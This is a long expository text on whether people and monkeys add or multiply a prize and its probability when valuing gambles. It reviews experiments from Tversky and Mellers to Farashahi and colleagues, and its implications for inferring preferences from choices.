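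A ticket with several possible prizes has no single probability to add. Suppose it pays £60 with probability 0.5, £20 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. Its expected value is 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = £36. If the adder adds up all the prizes and all the probabilities, the probabilities make no difference, because they always sum to 1. If the adder counts only the winning outcomes, the score depends on how those outcomes are divided. A spinner that pays £40 on half its face gives a 50% chance of £40, which scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. If somebody paints half of the winning area red and the other half blue, the spinner gives a 25% chance of £40 on red and a 25% chance of £40 on blue. The score rises to 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.4 + 0.25 = 1.3, although the overall chance of winning £40 is still 50%.

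Someone who adds also needs an exchange rate between money and probability, and any fixed rate eventually gives silly answers, because prizes can keep growing while probability can't exceed 1. If £100 scores one point and certainty scores one point, a one-in-a-million chance of £10,000 scores just over 100 and beats a sure £9,000, which scores 91. Someone who multiplies needs no exchange rate. Counting in pence instead of pounds makes every product a hundred times larger, which doesn't change the ranking.

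### When a sum and a product agree

A person who added the logarithms of the prize and the chance would make the same choices as one who multiplied the prize by the chance, because logarithms turn products into sums. For example, a 50% chance of £40 and a 70% chance of £30 give products of 20 and 21. In base-10 logarithms, the sums are 1.602 − 0.301 = 1.301 and 1.477 − 0.155 = 1.322, so both people would choose the second gamble.

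A sum can also be rewritten as a product, because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The product e^(prize/100) × e^probability ranks tickets exactly as the sum prize/100 + probability does.

But logarithms don't work as well for the tickets that caused the trouble above, because zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm. Treating the logarithm of zero as minus infinity puts every hopeless ticket in last place, as the product does, but then a zero for either the prize or the chance overrides any value of the other, which can't happen in an ordinary sum. For a pure loss, one can take the logarithm of its size and reverse the ranking, but this gives no way to score a ticket that might win or lose. With several prizes, the logarithm of 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 doesn't split into a part for the prizes and a part for the probabilities. So adding and multiplying are interchangeable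 only for tickets that offer one gain at some chance above zero, and only when the person adds logarithms. The adder adds the raw numbers, which is a different rule even for those tickets.

### The fan test

Psychologists can look for the rule in people's judgements without first knowing how much those people value money. They pair every prize with every probability (a factorial design), ask people to judge each gamble, and plot the judgements against the prize, with one line for each probability. The table gives the numbers for such a plot with three prizes and two probabilities.

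| Rule and chance | £20 | £60 | £100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying, 80% | 16 | 48 | 80 |
| Multiplying, 20% | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Gap between the lines | 12 | 36 | 60 |
| Adding, 80% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Adding, 20% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Gap between the lines | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

When people multiply the prize by the chance of winning it, a better chance raises the value more when the prize is bigger, so the lines fan out. When they add the two, a better chance raises the value by the same amount for every prize, so the lines are parallel. Valuing money unevenly or misjudging the odds bends the lines or changes the spacing between them, but doesn't change whether they fan out or stay parallel.

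The psychologist Amos Tversky ran an early version of this test in 1967. As Stewart recounts, he asked prison inmates for the lowest price at which they would sell a simple gamble. The effect of the prize on the price depended on the probability of winning, so the lines on a graph would fan out. This dependence disappeared when Tversky took the logarithm of the prices, as it should if the prices are products. He rejected the adding rule and concluded that people multiply a subjective probability by a utility equal to the amount of money raised to a power.

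Anderson and Shanteau (1970), in *Information integration in risky decision making*, used more complicated bets, each with one chance to win money and a separate, independent chance to lose some. Ten undergraduates judged what the bets were worth. The researchers assumed that people multiply within each half and then add the halves:

worth of bet = weight of winning × worth of the gain + weight of losing × worth of the loss

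The multiplying part worked quite well in all four experimental conditions, but the adding part had more serious discrepancies. These arose in the sum of gain and loss, which expected utility also contains, so they are not evidence about adding a prize to its probability. The experiment therefore supports the multiplication in the expected-utility formula better than the addition.

Later work on gambles with several outcomes also found problems with that formula. Payne and Braunstein (1978), in *Risky choice*, tracked what information people looked at while choosing among gambles with three outcomes. Most people processed the information in ways that didn't fit a model like Anderson and Shanteau's, and the misfit grew as the choices became more complex. Weber, Anderson and Birnbaum (1992), in *A Theory of Perceived Risk and Attractiveness*, asked people how attractive and how risky various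 lotteries were. Based on the answers, they replaced the sum of probability-times-utility products with an average that gives each outcome a relative weight.

### Prices fan out, ratings run parallel

Mellers and colleagues found that the result of the fan test depends on what people are asked. They combined six prizes, from $3 to $56.70, with six chances of winning, from 5% to 94%. About 40 students stated the most they would pay to play each gamble, and about 40 others rated its attractiveness from 0 to 80. The lines fanned out for the stated prices but were nearly parallel for the ratings.

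If half the students had looked only at the prize and the other half only at the odds, the group's average lines would have been parallel even though no student had added the two. The researchers therefore plotted each student's answers separately and found that the overwhelming majority responded to both.

The two questions also produced different rankings. A 94% chance of $3 and a 5% chance of $56.70 both have an expected value of just over $2.80. In one pair of groups, students rated the first bet higher, at an average of 55 against 42, but would pay less for it, $2.03 against $3.12. Adding the chance of winning to the prize in hundreds of dollars gives the same order as the ratings, with 0.97 for the first bet and 0.62 for the second. Even when the chance of winning $56.70 was 17%, which made that bet's expected value more than three times that of the $3 bet, 54% of the raters found the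 $3 bet more attractive. Of the students who named prices, 89% put the higher price on the $56.70 bet.

Mellers and colleagues explain this with a "change-of-process" theory, in which people keep the same utilities and subjective probabilities but multiply them to set a price and add them to give a rating. With 22 fitted numbers, the theory left at most 1.4% of the variation unexplained in each of four sets of 36 averages.

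The raters may have multiplied too. A scale from 0 to 80 has no natural units, and if people report something like the logarithm of a gamble's worth, a product will give parallel lines. Stevenson found roughly parallel lines for ratings of investments in 1986 and interpreted them this way. Changes in ranking are harder to explain like that, because stretching a scale can't put two gambles in a different order. But Tversky, Sattath and Slovic had a theory that could explain them, in which people always multiply but raise the prize and the probability to different powers depending on the task. The prize then counts for more when the answer is itself a sum of money.

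Mellers and colleagues tested this by comparing steps between prizes. In Tversky's theory, a change of task stretches or shrinks all the steps (measured in logarithms) by the same factor. So if going from $3 to $9.70 matters more than going from $17.50 to $56.70 when people set prices, it must also matter more when they give ratings. The researchers worked out which improvements in the odds each step could outweigh, and found that the lower step mattered more for prices and less for ratings. The evidence from the ratings is fairly clear, but the evidence from the prices is weaker because it depends on two differences between average prices, of 3 cents and 8 cents, although the other pair of groups showed a similar pattern.

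They also tried gambles for which adding is absurd. One group of 49 students rated gambles that included losses, and another 60 rated a set that also included prizes at or near zero. Some students' lines were still parallel on either side of zero, with the effect of probability reversed for losses, like the repaired adder above. Other students' lines fanned out. In the second group, both kinds of student rated a prize of zero as neutral, whatever the chance of winning it. The order of the ratings also changed in a way that fits the researchers' hunch that more people multiply when the gambles include zeros and losses. People may add only when doing so gives no obviously absurd result. If so, an observer who has seen them rate only ordinary prizes will be wrong about how they value zeros and losses.

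In a second set of experiments, the same people did every task. *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making* (Mellers, Chang and colleagues, 1992) examined 55 pairs of gambles. In each pair, the two gambles had the same expected value, but one offered a likelier prize and the other a larger one. The 48 students' median ratings favoured the likelier prize in 89% of pairs, but their median selling prices favoured it in only 2%. The pattern was much the same for another 24 students, who knew they would play some of the gambles they ranked higher for real money. For losses, too, the plotted ratings formed nearly parallel lines and the prices fanned out.

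The students also said which gamble in each pair they would rather play and how strongly they preferred it. These answers favoured the likelier prize in 60% of pairs, between the figures for ratings and prices, which complicates inferring preferences from choices. Stewart wrote in 2011 that he couldn't tell whether choices would resemble prices or ratings, and that he knew of no direct comparison of adding and multiplying in choice data. Later experiments on monkeys and people, described in the next section, made that comparison.

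### How an observer misreads the adder

Suppose an observer watches the adder and assumes that the adder multiplies. To allow for different attitudes to money, the observer scores each ticket as

probability × prize^a

When a is 1, this is the expected value. When a is below 1, each extra pound matters less than the one before, and when a is above 1, it matters more.

The adder first takes a 20% chance of £100 over a 70% chance of £40, because 1.2 is more than 1.1. To explain this, the observer needs 0.2 × 100^a to be greater than 0.7 × 40^a. Dividing both sides by 0.2 × 40^a gives 2.5^a > 3.5, which is true only if a is above 1.37, so the adder seems to value big prizes disproportionately.

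Next, the adder takes a sure £30 over a 25% chance of £100, because 1.3 is more than 1.25. The observer needs 30^a to be greater than 0.25 × 100^a, so 3.33^a must be less than 4, and a must be below 1.15.

No value of a fits both choices, and any value between 1.15 and 1.37 fits neither. An observer who uses softmax can still attribute one or both choices to chance, and will think the adder is erratic, even though the adder would make the same two choices every time.

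Stewart used a simulation to show how hard randomness in choices can make it to identify the rule behind them. His simulated chooser valued a gamble at one third of the subjective probability plus one third of the utility plus one third of their product, and chose with some randomness. The gambles combined five chances, from 10% to 90%, with five prizes, from 20 to 100, and the chooser faced every possible pair of gambles. Stewart then fitted a purely additive model and a purely multiplicative one, estimating the level of randomness separately for each. Their log-likelihoods, which measure how well a model predicts the choices, were −201.06 and −201.31, so the choices were only about 1.3 times as probable under the additive model as under the multiplicative one. Stewart concluded that nobody can distinguish the two rules using choices between gambles this simple.

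That may be too strong. There are 300 different pairs, and tossing a coin for each would score about −208, so Stewart's imaginary chooser was close to guessing. A more consistent chooser should reveal more, and so should tickets with zeros, losses or several prizes, which he left out.

How often people make mistakes may also help show whether they add or multiply. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* (Cao, Tsetsos and Zhang, 2022) compares a choice between a 90% and an 80% chance of £1 with a choice between a 50% and a 30% chance of 50p. The expected values differ by 10p in both choices. If people add the pounds to the probability, the gap is 0.1 in the first choice and 0.2 in the second, so they should make fewer mistakes in the second.

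The observer could also drop the formula prize^a and allow any utility function. If the utility of nothing is 0 and the utility of £100 is 1, the first choice requires the utility of £40 to be less than 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or 0.286, and the second requires the utility of £30 to be more than 0.25. A utility function can satisfy both, but it has an odd shape. The first £30 is worth more than 0.25, the next £10 less than 0.036, and the last £60 more than 0.714. According to this function, the adder cares little about getting £40 rather than £30 but a great deal about getting £100 rather than £40. The real adder values every pound equally, but the observer can't rule out this function from two choices, since someone with a £30 train fare to pay and a £100 debt to settle might have it.

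A third choice, which halves both chances in the second, rules it out. The adder now chooses between a 50% chance of £30 and a 12.5% chance of £100. These score 0.8 and 1.125, so the adder switches to the £100. An observer who multiplies by the stated chance must conclude that the utility of £30 is less than 0.25, having just concluded that it is more. So no utility function fits all three choices.

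The observer can still assume that the adder multiplies by supposing that the adder also distorts the probabilities. If the utility of a prize is e^(prize/100) and the weight of a chance is e^probability, their product correctly predicts every choice the adder makes between tickets with a single prize. But the inferred preferences are still wrong, because they imply that the hundredth pound matters about 2.7 times as much as the first.

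This mistake can lead a machine to choose badly for the adder, even if it has predicted all of the adder's past choices correctly. Suppose the machine keeps the inferred utilities but treats the distorted probabilities as an error and replaces them with the true ones. It then has to choose for the adder between a sure £60 and a 50% chance of £100. The sure £60 has a utility of e^0.6 = 1.82, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2.72 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.86, so the machine buys the gamble. The adder would have taken the £60, which scores 1.6 against 1.5 for the gamble. Someone who multiplied and valued every pound equally would also have taken the £60, because the gamble's expected value is £50.

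An observer who knows that the adder adds must still decide whether the adding is part of what the adder wants or a mistake. If it is part of what the adder wants, a helpful machine should buy tickets that cannot win. If it is a mistake, the machine should keep the value of the prizes and multiply it by the chances. Most people would surely call it a mistake, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that this judgement must come from outside the choices.

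### Why risky choices can still help

Gambles are still useful for learning what people want. A choice between a sure £40 and a sure £100 shows only that someone prefers more money, whereas a choice between a sure £40 and some chance of £100 gives some evidence of how much more they value the £100. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) makes this argument precise for people who multiply the value of a prize by the chance of winning it.

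One model describes someone who repeatedly makes a yes-or-no decision that has a right answer, such as an emergency room doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The doctor can make two mistakes, treating a patient needlessly or missing a heart attack, and an observer wants to know how the doctor weighs one against the other. Only the relative weights affect the decision, so one number, c, is enough to describe them. Needless treatment has weight c, a missed heart attack has weight 1 − c, and a correct decision has weight zero.

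If a patient has a probability q of having a heart attack, the expected costs are

treating: (1 − q) × c

not treating: q × (1 − c)

Treating has the lower expected loss whenever q is greater than c. A doctor who minimises expected loss therefore treats every patient whose probability of a heart attack is above c. If that threshold is 25%, the loss is 0.25 for needless treatment and 0.75 for a missed heart attack, so the doctor considers a missed heart attack three times as bad.

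If the tests were instead perfect, q would always be 0 or 1, and every doctor would treat the sick and send the healthy home, whatever their value of c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can recover c from such decisions. For any margin of error below 0.25, there is some value of c for which the estimate will miss by at least that margin at least half the time, however many decisions the observer sees. Their other example is quarantine. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whose perfectly accurate test was negative. But when a traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people may disagree, and an observer can learn from their decisions how they weigh freedom against public health.

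(Laidlaw and Russell call these decisions uncertain. Decision theorists often call a choice risky when the person knows the probabilities, as the doctor does here, and keep "uncertain" for cases in which the person has to learn them from experience.)

The number of decisions the observer needs depends on how many of them are close calls. To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of missing by more, it is enough to see

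ln(2/δ) ÷ (d × ε) decisions

where d is roughly how densely the patients' probabilities cluster around the threshold. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then d is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If close calls are a tenth as common, the observer needs 738. No method can do better than this by more than a constant factor.

The result also holds for some kinds of bad decision-making. A rushed doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, the same formula applies, with each patient's probability based only on those two measurements. If the observer doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, they can still learn c under an extra smoothness condition, but they need far more data. Halving the margin of error can then require about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.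 An observer can also estimate c separately for insured and uninsured patients to check whether the doctor weighs mistakes differently for the two groups.

These results are more hopeful than most results on people who plan badly, partly because they assume only certain kinds of fault. The doctor may overlook some evidence but still minimises expected loss given the rest. The observer must also know the true probabilities, which Laidlaw and Russell admit is rare in practice. They also list the assumption of expected utility as a limitation, and leave other rules, such as prospect theory, to future work.

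That assumption matters a great deal if the doctor adds. Suppose the harm of needless treatment is 5 and the harm of a missed heart attack is 45, nine times as bad. A doctor who multiplies treats every patient whose probability of a heart attack is above 10%. A doctor who adds, like the repaired adder, gives treatment a harm score of 0.05 + (1 − q) and no treatment a score of 0.45 + q. These are equal when q is 0.3, so this doctor treats only patients above 30%. An observer who expects multiplication will infer that c is 0.3 and that a missed heart attack is only 2.3 times as bad as needless treatment, and will grow more confident in this wrong estimate after seeing the doctor's decisions about more patients.

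Changing the stakes would expose the error. If both costs doubled, to 10 and 90, the doctor who multiplies would keep a threshold of 10%, while the doctor who adds would lower theirs from 30% to 10%.

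## Monkeys and people choosing between gambles

In *Flexible combination of reward information across primates* (2019), Farashahi, Donahue and colleagues tested whether students and rhesus macaques add or multiply when choosing between gambles. They suspected that the rule depends on whether the chooser can see the odds (risk) or has to learn them from wins and losses (uncertainty). Both species mostly multiplied under risk and mostly added under uncertainty.

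### Three tasks

In the gambling task, each option was a bar on a screen. The bar's colour showed the size of the prize (juice or water for the monkeys, points for the students), and the share of the bar in that colour showed the chance of winning it. Some bars had only one colour and offered a small prize for certain. Three monkeys made 108,272 choices over 146 sessions by looking at the bar they wanted. The 64 students faced 63 pairs of options, four times each.

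In the other two tasks, the chooser didn't see the probabilities. Each trial offered two coloured targets, each marked with a prize of 1, 2, 4 or 8 units, and the prizes varied from trial to trial. One target gave its prize 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the chooser could learn which was which only from experience. In the mixed learning task, the 80% target stayed the same in the stable environment and swapped every 20 or 40 trials in the volatile one. In the reversal task, it swapped in both conditions, every 80 trials in the less volatile one and every 20 in the more volatile one.

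To compare rules in these tasks, the researchers needed to know what odds the chooser had in mind. They assumed that the chooser's estimate for a target moves part of the way towards each result:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and wins and losses can have different learning rates. With learning rates of 0.4 for wins and 0.1 for losses, an estimate of 50% rises to 70% after a win, then falls to 63% after a loss. The two targets' estimates always add up to 100%.

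### Mixing a sum with a product

The researchers fitted three families of models: additive, multiplicative and hybrid. A hybrid model mixes the weighted sum with the product:

value = (1 − b) × (a × prize + (1 − a) × probability) + b × (prize × probability)

Here b is the mixing weight, which is 0 for a pure adder and 1 for a pure multiplier, and a is the share of the additive part that goes to the prize. (The full model also multiplies everything by a constant that sets how consistent the choices are.)

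Suppose one gamble offers a 30% chance of 4 points and another offers an 80% chance of 1 point. With a at 0.1, the sums are 0.67 and 0.82, so an additive chooser prefers the likelier prize. The products are 1.2 and 0.8, so a multiplicative chooser prefers the larger one. A hybrid chooser switches from the likelier prize to the larger one when b rises above about 0.27.

Each family had four versions. One used the stated prizes and probabilities, one allowed value to change nonlinearly with prize size, one allowed people to distort probabilities, and one allowed both. A softmax rule turned the values into choice probabilities. The researchers compared the twelve models using methods that penalize extra parameters, so that a hybrid wouldn't rank first merely because it was more flexible.

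### The mixing weights

Multiplicative models and mostly multiplicative hybrids best described the gambling choices, while additive models and mostly additive hybrids did best in both learning tasks. The median mixing weights followed the same pattern.

| Task | Monkeys | People |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles with stated probabilities | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Mixed learning, stable | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Mixed learning, volatile | 0.15 | 0.09 |
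| Reversals every 80 trials | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Reversals every 20 trials | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The monkeys' weights for the learning tasks come from 316 sessions of mixed learning and 118 of reversals, and the people's come from 46 students in mixed learning and 38 in reversals.

A mixing weight of 0.08 doesn't mean that someone multiplies 8% of the time, and its size depends on the unit of reward. Suppose a monkey's choices give weights of 1 to drops of juice, 4 to probability and 1 to their product. The mixing weight is then 1/6, or 0.17. If the researcher counts juice in spoonfuls of eight drops instead, the first and last weights become 8, and the mixing weight rises to 8/20, or 0.40, although the monkey's choices are the same. The students' prizes went up to 4 points in one task and 8 in the others, so units are unlikely to explain a fall from 0.89 to about 0.1. Comparing families of models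 avoids the problem, because changing the unit doesn't change any family's best predictions.

The evidence that anyone switched rules is weaker, because no monkey did both the gambling and the learning tasks, and the researchers recruited students for the two separately. Besides the source of the probabilities, the displays also differed. Gamblers saw the chance as an area and the prize as a colour, while the students in the learning tasks saw the prize as a number. A cleaner test would give the same people the same targets twice, with the odds printed on them only the second time.

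### Exclusions and simulated choosers

The researchers excluded 4 of 50 students from the mixed learning task and 12 of 50 from the reversal task because they didn't pick the likelier target clearly more often than chance. This rule mostly removes people who hadn't learned the odds, rather than people who care about prizes or multiply. Someone who knew the odds and multiplied would choose the likelier target in eight of the tasks' ten combinations of prizes and be indifferent in a ninth. When the researchers fitted models to the choices of the 12 students excluded from the reversal task, they found no sign of a different strategy.

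The researchers also simulated hybrid choosers with known settings and checked whether their method could recover them. It recovered the mixing weight well, and usually identified the dominant rule unless the weight was near 0.5. In the reversal task, its mistakes tended to favour multiplication when the chooser gave prizes a small weight relative to probability. The real choosers did give prizes a small weight, so this bias can't explain why they looked like adders. But each simulated data set had 4,000 trials, while the students made 252 choices between gambles and at most 240 in any one learning condition, so the simulations are weaker evidence of how well the method works for individual students than of how well it works with plenty of data.

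### What separates an adder from a multiplier here

In the learning tasks, adding and multiplying rarely predict different choices. When the odds are known to be 80% and 20%, an adder who gives 1 point per unit of prize and 8 points for certainty makes the same choice as a multiplier for every combination of prizes, except the one where the multiplier is indifferent. The evidence therefore has to come from choosers who are still unsure of the odds, and from how often they make mistakes.

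Suppose the chooser's estimates are only 60% and 40%. A multiplier cares about the ratio between the prizes, so if the less likely target offers twice as much, they choose it whether the prizes are 1 and 2 or 2 and 4. For the adder, the probability gap is worth 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 points, which is more than the difference between prizes of 1 and 2 but less than the difference between prizes of 2 and 4. They therefore choose the likelier target in the first case and the larger prize in the second.

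When the prizes are equal, mistakes help distinguish multipliers from adders. If the estimated probabilities are 80% and 20%, the likelier target's advantage in expected value is 0.6 when both prizes are 1, and 2.4 when both are 4. With a softmax temperature of 1, a multiplier picks the likelier target 65% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second. For an adder, the likelier target has the same advantage in both cases, so an adder should pick it equally often.

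### Why adding might help

Farashahi and colleagues think that adding is useful because it keeps probability and prize separate. If the odds keep changing, earlier estimates of them become unreliable, and the chooser can put less weight on probability and more on the prize, which is visible. A chooser who has already merged the two into a single value can't adjust them separately. To adapt while multiplying, the chooser would need utility or probability curves that change from one environment to the next, and economists usually treat these curves as fixed.

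The choices fit this account. In the mixed learning task, volatility raised the weight on the prize relative to probability in both species. The ratio of the two weights grew by about 70% in monkeys and 60% in people (median increases of 0.53 and 0.47 in its logarithm, assuming natural logarithms). In the reversal task, the logarithm rose by only 0.16 in monkeys and 0.20 in people, as the researchers expected because volatility changed less. The evidence for people in that task is weak, since the 95% confidence interval (−0.01 to 0.27) includes zero. Volatility had no consistent effect on the mixing weight.

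But a chooser who multiplies probability by prize can also give prizes more influence when the odds are unreliable, by moving the probability estimates closer together. Suppose the estimates are 80% for a prize of 1 and 20% for a prize of 2. Multiplying gives values of 0.8 and 0.4, which favours the smaller prize. If the chooser trusts the estimates less and treats them as 60% and 40%, the values become 0.6 and 0.8, which favours the larger prize. Some of the multiplicative models had a probability curve that could make much of this adjustment, but they still described the learning choices less well. The need for flexibility therefore doesn't by itself explain why people and monkeys would add, although the evidence that they behave as if they add remains.

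### Other learning experiments

Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, had 75 people bet on races between two cars. The screen showed the possible winnings, but people had to learn which car was more likely to win. An additive model described their bets better than a multiplicative model with the same number of parameters. The difference in Bayesian information criterion was 690 in a stable environment and 321 in a volatile one, and a difference of 10 counts as strong. Models with only prizes or only probabilities did much worse, so people were using both.

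When the odds became volatile, the same people put less weight on probability (0.44, down from 0.57) and more on the prize. Some researchers read the weight on probability as an attitude to risk. *Bidirectional modulation of reward-guided decision making by dopamine* (2025), a drug study that tried both the additive and the multiplicative model, treats a weight above 0.5 as risk aversion and one below 0.5 as risk seeking. By that reading, the people betting on cars went from avoiding risk to seeking it. A simpler explanation is that they still wanted the same things but had less reason to trust their estimates of the odds.

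The pattern also holds for pain. *Impaired adaptation of learning to contingency volatility in internalizing psychopathology* (Gagne, Zika and colleagues, 2020) studied 86 people, some of whom had depression or an anxiety disorder. The participants chose between two shapes to win money in one version of the task and to avoid electric shocks in another. The additive model predicted their choices better, with an error score of 26,164 against 27,801 for the multiplicative model, a difference almost seven times its standard error. The researchers compared simple versions of the two models first and then refined only the additive one, so they didn't test whether similar refinements would improve the multiplicative model.

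Rouault, Drugowitsch and Koechlin (2019), in *Prefrontal mechanisms combining rewards and beliefs in human decision-making*, tested the product more directly. Their 22 participants chose between two slot machines, one of which paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, with occasional swaps. If people multiply, what drives the choice is the difference between two products, which the researchers rewrote as

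p₁v₁ − p₂v₂ = ½ [(v₁ + v₂)(p₁ − p₂) + (p₁ + p₂)(v₁ − v₂)]

Here p is the chance of a payout and v is the value of the prize. Because p₁ + p₂ is 1 in this task, the second part is just the difference between the prizes. The first part implies that a gap in the odds should matter more when the prizes add up to more money, but the participants showed no such effect. That counts against expected utility even if people distort both money and probabilities, because the formula holds for distorted values too.

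Rouault and colleagues proposed a different model, called MIX. For each machine, it adds the person's belief that the machine is currently the better one to the machine's share of the total value on offer, called its normalized utility. Prizes of €2 and €10, for example, become 1/6 and 5/6. The utilities also include a running average of past payouts, which had about four times as much weight as the prizes on the screen. MIX predicted the participants' choices better than the model with distorted money and probabilities.

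Normalizing the prizes makes the dispute between adding and multiplying harder to settle. If v₁ + v₂ is always 1, the formula above becomes ½ [(p₁ − p₂) + (v₁ − v₂)], so multiplying chances by normalized prizes leads to the same choices as adding them with equal weights. A person who is certain which machine is better puts the chances at 80% and 20%, a gap of 0.6, so a gap in belief counts for 0.6 times as much as a gap in utility. Someone who multiplies would therefore give belief a weight of 0.6 ÷ 1.6 = 0.375, while the participants' average was 0.69. Even if someone who multiplies thought the better machine always paid, the weight would only reach 0.5.

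This is good evidence against the idea that people multiply undistorted beliefs by normalized prizes. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they normalize the prizes and also exaggerate the odds, because exaggerating the odds would raise the weight on belief. Rouault and colleagues rejected a distorted expected-utility model, but that model doesn't normalize prizes, so rejecting it doesn't rule out this combination.

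Ghambaryan, Gutkin and colleagues (2021), in *Additively Combining Utilities and Beliefs*, reviewed MIX alongside the work of Farashahi and colleagues. They note that normalizing reduces the pull of huge, very unlikely prizes, one of the adder's faults described in the previous section. A one-in-a-million chance of £10,000 and a sure £9,000 have normalized prizes of 0.53 and 0.47, so with equal weights the £9,000 easily wins because it is certain. They also report Koechlin's suggestion that stated odds are like an extremely volatile environment, because each trial is unrelated to the last, and that people add there too, with equal weights. If so, the gamblers in the 2019 study might not have been multiplying. But a sum with equal weights exactly reproduces the product only when the two chances add up to 1, and in the gambling task they usually didn't. Ghambaryan and colleagues present no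 new data, and they say that experiments had tested MIX at only one level of volatility.

Soltani and Koechlin (2021), in *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex*, mention an experiment in which people added rather than multiplied even though they could see the odds. This is another complication for a simple split between risk and uncertainty.

These learning studies support one another less than their number suggests, because they share a design. Each has two options whose chances add up to 1, so telling a sum from a product depends largely on the total on offer. A newer experiment, *Shared effects of one's own and others' experiences during reinforcement learning* (2026), instead had 79 people decide whether to take a single gamble. They knew the prize but had to learn the chance of winning it. Both affected the decision, and a better chance made more difference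 when the prize was larger. This interaction was smaller than either separate effect (0.24, against 1.35 for the prize and 1.42 for the chance), but a purely additive rule predicts no interaction.

Many researchers still assume that people multiply. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* (2025) reanalysed the choices of 18 people in the same kind of task. All of its models calculate expected value, which the paper describes as a very common approach. If people were adding instead, some of the resulting misfit could distort the estimates of how they learn.

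### Comparing attributes without valuing the options

An additive formula can fit even if the chooser never works out what either option is worth. The difference between two weighted sums is

w₁(prize A − prize B) + w₂(probability A − probability B)

so a person can compare the prizes, compare the probabilities, and weigh one comparison against the other. A product doesn't generally split up like this. Farashahi and colleagues draw attention to this reading themselves, and think that the main difference between the two strategies is whether the chooser has to merge the attributes before deciding.

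Their recordings from monkeys' brains fit the idea. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and choice, they found 45 neurons that responded to the difference between the two prizes. When volatility led a monkey to give prizes more weight, these neurons tended to respond more strongly to the difference (a correlation of 0.27). The response to the sum of the prizes showed no such link. The correlation is modest, and a brain that compares prizes might still calculate an overall value elsewhere.

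Later recordings provide evidence both that monkeys compare attributes and that they form an overall value. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values* (2025), two monkeys chose between drinks, with one bar showing each drink's sweetness and another showing the chance of getting it. The researchers concluded from the choices and brain activity that the monkeys compared attributes, even though the odds were shown. In *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, monkeys had to learn slowly changing odds and combine them with prizes shown on the screen. That is close to the task in which Farashahi's monkeys added, yet the researchers found amygdala neurons whose activity matched the combined value of an option. *Dynamic coding and sequential integration of multiple reward attributes* (2025) found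 that prize and probability had separate effects on two monkeys' choices, and that expected value also had an effect. Monkeys may do both, and neither process seems limited to risk or to uncertainty.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to infer a utility function. Gagne and colleagues' final model raises the difference between the two magnitudes to a power. Unless that power is 1, the model compares two options without giving either one a value of its own, and the comparisons can go round in a circle. Suppose someone scores a probability gap at 8 points for the whole range from impossible to certain, and a prize gap at the square root of the difference in pounds. They choose among three tickets:

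| Ticket | Prize | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A | £3 | 30% |
| B | £2 | 40% |
| C | £1 | 50% |

Ticket A beats B because a £1 gap scores 1 and a gap of 10 percentage points scores 0.8. B beats C for the same reason. But C beats A, because the £2 gap scores 1.41 and the 20-point gap scores 1.6. No utility function can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. An observer who saw only the choices between neighbouring tickets could fit a utility function to them perfectly, but would then buy this person A when they would rather have C.

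## The dispute over choices with an unavailable third option

Under the softmax rule, a third option never changes the odds between the other two. Psychologists have tested this with third options that people can see but can't take. Suppose a customer is choosing between two kettles, and a third kettle on the shelf is labeled "sold out". The third kettle doesn't change how well the other two work, so it shouldn't affect which one the customer buys. If it does, an observer can't infer how much the customer values the two kettles without knowing what else was on the shelf.

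Researchers call an unavailable third option a distractor. They disagree about whether a valuable distractor makes people better or worse at choosing between two gambles. The dispute is now about whether people value a gamble by adding its probability and payoff or by multiplying them.

### Two opposite claims

Cao and colleagues review some earlier experiments in which people found it harder to pick the better of two good options when the distractor, a third option they couldn't choose, was valuable. One explanation is divisive normalization, in which the brain divides the value of each option by the total value in view. If two options are worth 6 and 4 and the distractor is worth 2, the gap between the options shrinks to 2/12, or 0.17. If the distractor is worth 10, it shrinks to 2/20, or 0.10, so the options are harder to tell apart.

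In 2014, Chau and colleagues reported the opposite for gambles, with people making more mistakes when the distractor was poor. This may be because a valuable distractor slows the decision and so makes it more accurate. Gluth, Spektor and Rieskamp ran further experiments in 2018 and attributed the effect to statistical artefacts. In *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* (2020), Chau, Law and colleagues defended the effect, at least for choices between gambles of similar value. The effect tended to reverse when the choice was easier.

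Both sides used the same task. People first learned how the colour and angle of a bar represented the size of a prize and the chance of winning it. In each trial, a tenth of a second after the bars appeared, orange boxes marked the two that people could choose, and a purple box marked the unavailable distractor if there was one. People had 1.5 seconds to choose. Each person made 150 choices with a distractor and 150 without one.

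### The same effect with no distractor

Cao and colleagues reanalysed five datasets from this task, covering 21 people from the original brain-scanning study and 123 from Gluth's experiments. For each trial with a distractor, they found the trials that offered the same two gambles without one. They then analysed these two-gamble trials as if the distractor had been on the screen.

People chose the better gamble more often when the imaginary distractor was more valuable. The pattern was almost the same as with real distractors, and the small difference was not statistically significant. Nobody saw the imaginary distractors, so something about the two available gambles must have produced the pattern.

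The cause was probably how the original researchers chose the trials, which were the same for every participant. They kept redrawing combinations of gambles until the distractor's expected value was nearly unrelated to the gap in expected value between the other two. But this left the distractor's value correlated with the gap between those two gambles' sums, at 0.31 over all the trials and 0.52 over the harder ones.

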